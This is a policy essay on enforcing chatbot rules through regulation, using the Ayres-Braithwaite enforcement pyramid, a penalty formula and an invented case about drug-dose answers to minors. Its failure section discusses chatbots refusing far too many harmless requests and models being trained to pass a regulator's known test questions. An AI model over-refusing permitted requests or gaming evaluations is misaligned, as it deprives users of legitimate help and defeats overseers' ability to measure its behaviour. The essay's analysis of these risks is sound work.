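Large chatbots have so many conversations that a regulator could measure the rate of a common fault much faster than it could for cars. As with cars, the rate should count only occasions when the rule applies, so the regulator needs to know how many users asked the kind of question the rule covers.

Repeated tests can also give false confidence. If testers send 3,000 rewordings of one question, they learn much less than from 3,000 different questions.

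Enforcement based on counting violations suits frequent, limited harms. Some harms, such as chatbot-assisted terrorist attacks, are so rare and severe that a regulator can't wait for a second one to see whether the rate has fallen. For these, the regulator has to measure the steps that come before the harm, such as how often the model gives useful help to a tester who claims a violent purpose. The most serious dangers also require tests and restrictions before release.

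### Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid

Since the premises hold to different degrees, no single sanction will suit every case. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that regulators do best with a range of sanctions that they apply in order of severity, starting with the mildest. The book shows the range as a pyramid because regulators should use the mild sanctions at the bottom most often. Its example goes from persuasion through a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution and a temporary shutdown to permanent loss of a license.

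A regulator with only one drastic sanction has little real power, because companies know the regulator will rarely use it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency that can punish a television station only by taking it off the air. The public would not accept that for a minor offense, so minor offenses go unpunished. California's DMV had a similar problem with driverless cars until it gained milder sanctions in 2026.

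The pyramid also discourages delay. A company that can always negotiate may benefit from resisting first and complying later, but not when each refusal brings a heavier sanction. The theory claims that a more severe sanction at the top lets the regulator rely more on the milder measures at the bottom, because companies cooperate early to avoid the severe sanction.

Another advantage is that the regulator doesn't have to know why a company broke the rule. Braithwaite and Braithwaite make this point in *An Evolving Compliance Model for Tax Enforcement* about the Australian tax office, which adopted the pyramid for all its operations. Officials try cooperation first and escalate only if the taxpayer doesn't cooperate. This approach is well suited to regulating AI developers, because an outsider can rarely tell whether a company was unable to repair its model or unwilling to. *Designing safer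 health care through responsive regulation* adds that whenever the regulator escalates, it should also show the company how to return to a lower level of the pyramid.

The evidence for the pyramid is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show how effective those agencies were. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, cites Schell-Busey's finding in favor of combined sanctions, but combining sanctions isn't the same as escalating them gradually. Starting with persuasion would also be reckless for a fault that could kill many people, so a regulator must be free to start higher up the pyramid.

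### A design for AI developers

The driverless record and the pyramid together suggest a procedure with four parts.

The first is a notice that requires a cause and a deadline. A notice to an AI developer should always require the details that California's DMV may request about a driverless car. It should also require the developer to explain what went wrong, without accepting "not reported" as a cause, and to say whether the remedy changes the model, a filter, the access rules or something else.

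The second is a narrow restriction that lasts until the company shows that the behavior has changed. It should cover only the users, tools or topics that the fault affects, and the regulator should publish in advance the test the company must pass to end it. Waymo had no such published test for returning to California's freeways.

The third is a penalty that grows with exposure and recurrence, for example

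penalty = a × N × 2ʳ

where a is a base amount, N is the estimated number of violations, and r is the number of times the same fault has returned after a verified repair. N is the violation rate multiplied by the number of occasions on which the rule applied, so a company can't dilute the penalty by growing. For a first fault, the count would start only at the deadline. For a fault that has come back, it would start on the day of its return, because the company already had a test that should have caught it.

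The fourth is a much heavier penalty for concealment. As in the earlier example of a company hiding a crash, the total cost of getting caught has to exceed L/q, where L is the cost of an honest report and q is the chance of discovery. In serious cases, managers who approved the concealment should also be personally liable, as they would be under Britain's law on automated vehicles.

### An invented case: drug doses for teenagers

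Suppose a law bars chatbots from telling users under 18 how much of certain drugs to take to get high. Emergency advice and instructions for prescribed medicines are exempt. The law applies when the company knows, or should be able to tell, that a user is a minor. If it applied only when the company knew, a company could avoid it by never checking ages.

A regulator opens accounts as 15-year-old users and sends a popular chatbot 1,000 varied requests. Pharmacists review the answers and find that 40 (4%) break the rule. The company logs about 200,000 such requests a month from minors. If the test requests resemble the real ones, the chatbot is giving about 8,000 forbidden answers a month.

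1. **Day 1.** The regulator issues a notice. The company has to preserve its logs, explain the cause within two weeks, and repair the fault within 60 days.
2. **Day 3.** The company puts a filter on drug-dose questions from minors. Blocked users see advice on what to do in an overdose. A new test finds that 0.5% of requests still get a forbidden answer, which is about 1,000 a month. Adults can use the chatbot as before.
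3. **Day 14.** The company reports the cause. A recent update had trained the model on questions from nurses, and it had begun to give everyone the same detailed answers.
4. **Day 45.** The company has retrained the model on pairs of similar questions that call for different answers. It submits the new version for testing, with the filter off in the test accounts.
5. **Day 55.** The new version passes, and the company removes the filter from a tenth of minors' accounts. Two weeks later, after a check of the logs, it removes the rest.

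The test on day 45 needs to be large. By the rule of three, 3,000 requests without a forbidden answer would show only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to 200 forbidden answers a month. With 30,000 clean requests, that limit falls to 20 a month. Pharmacists can't read 30,000 answers, so an AI judge has to screen them first. To measure how much the judge misses, the regulator mixes in answers known to break the rule. If the judge misses a tenth of these, the 30,000 requests show only that the rate is below 1 in 9,000.

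The regulator also sends 1,000 harmless requests, such as whether a cough medicine causes drowsiness. If the old model refused 3% of these and the new one refuses 30%, the repair fails, even if the new model no longer gives the forbidden answers.

The company made its repair on time, so it pays no fine, although injured users could still sue. Suppose a new release three months later brings the fault back at a rate of 1%, or 2,000 forbidden answers a month, and the company takes a month to correct it. With a base amount of $100, the penalty is $100 × 2,000 × 2, or $400,000. If the same thing happened again, the penalty would be $800,000. A company that switched the filter back on within a day would pay a small fraction of that.

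Suppose the company had found the original fault months earlier and told the regulator that it knew of none. If an honest report would have cost the company $2 million and lying carried a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $10 million for lying to cost more, on average, than reporting.

If the same model were open-weight, the procedure would work only for the company's own app, not for copies run by others. The regulator could require the test only before the company published its next model.

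### Where the design could fail

The penalties might discourage companies from looking for faults, since a company can't conceal a fault it doesn't know about. The design reduces this risk by basing penalties on the regulator's own tests and by charging nothing for a first fault that the company repairs on time. A cooperative approach also gives the regulator more information. Ayres and Braithwaite describe coal mine safety directors who quietly showed inspectors problems that head office had refused to pay to fix. AI companies probably employ people who would do the same for a regulator they trusted. But leniency for honest companies also makes faults cheaper, as in the model by Admati and colleagues, so it shouldn't extend to faults that keep returning.

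Companies might instead make their chatbots refuse far too many requests. This is the most likely failure, because a refusal rarely leads to a penalty and the people it harms are hard to count. Testing whether chatbots answer harmless requests helps, but only for the kinds of requests the regulator thinks to include. The regulator should invite doctors, teachers and teenagers to add requests to the test. This fits Braithwaite's view that regulation needs third parties to keep companies from capturing it.

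A third worry is that verification would slow down safety updates, as it would if companies needed approval before every release, which carmakers in China need for updates related to autonomous driving. Under this design, a company can release a repair immediately and needs verification only to have the restriction lifted. Later updates would have to pass the same tests again, but software can run most of them within hours. The regulator should keep some test questions secret and replace them regularly, or companies will train their models to pass the test. Tax audits have a similar problem, since audited taxpayers also learn what the auditors missed.

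Finally, many regulators have no staff who could run such tests. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes a government department that was too inflexible with its staff and resources to adjust its inspections, even without the added difficulty of AI. National testing institutes could do some of the work, as the British and American ones did with Kimi K3, and regulators could charge developers for the cost. Sending the requests costs little, but judging the answers takes expertise, especially when they concern drugs or weapons. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), AI judges often disagreed about whether such answers were safe. A state that can't afford a few pharmacists and engineers would do better to enforce one narrow rule well than to announce a broad one it can't check.
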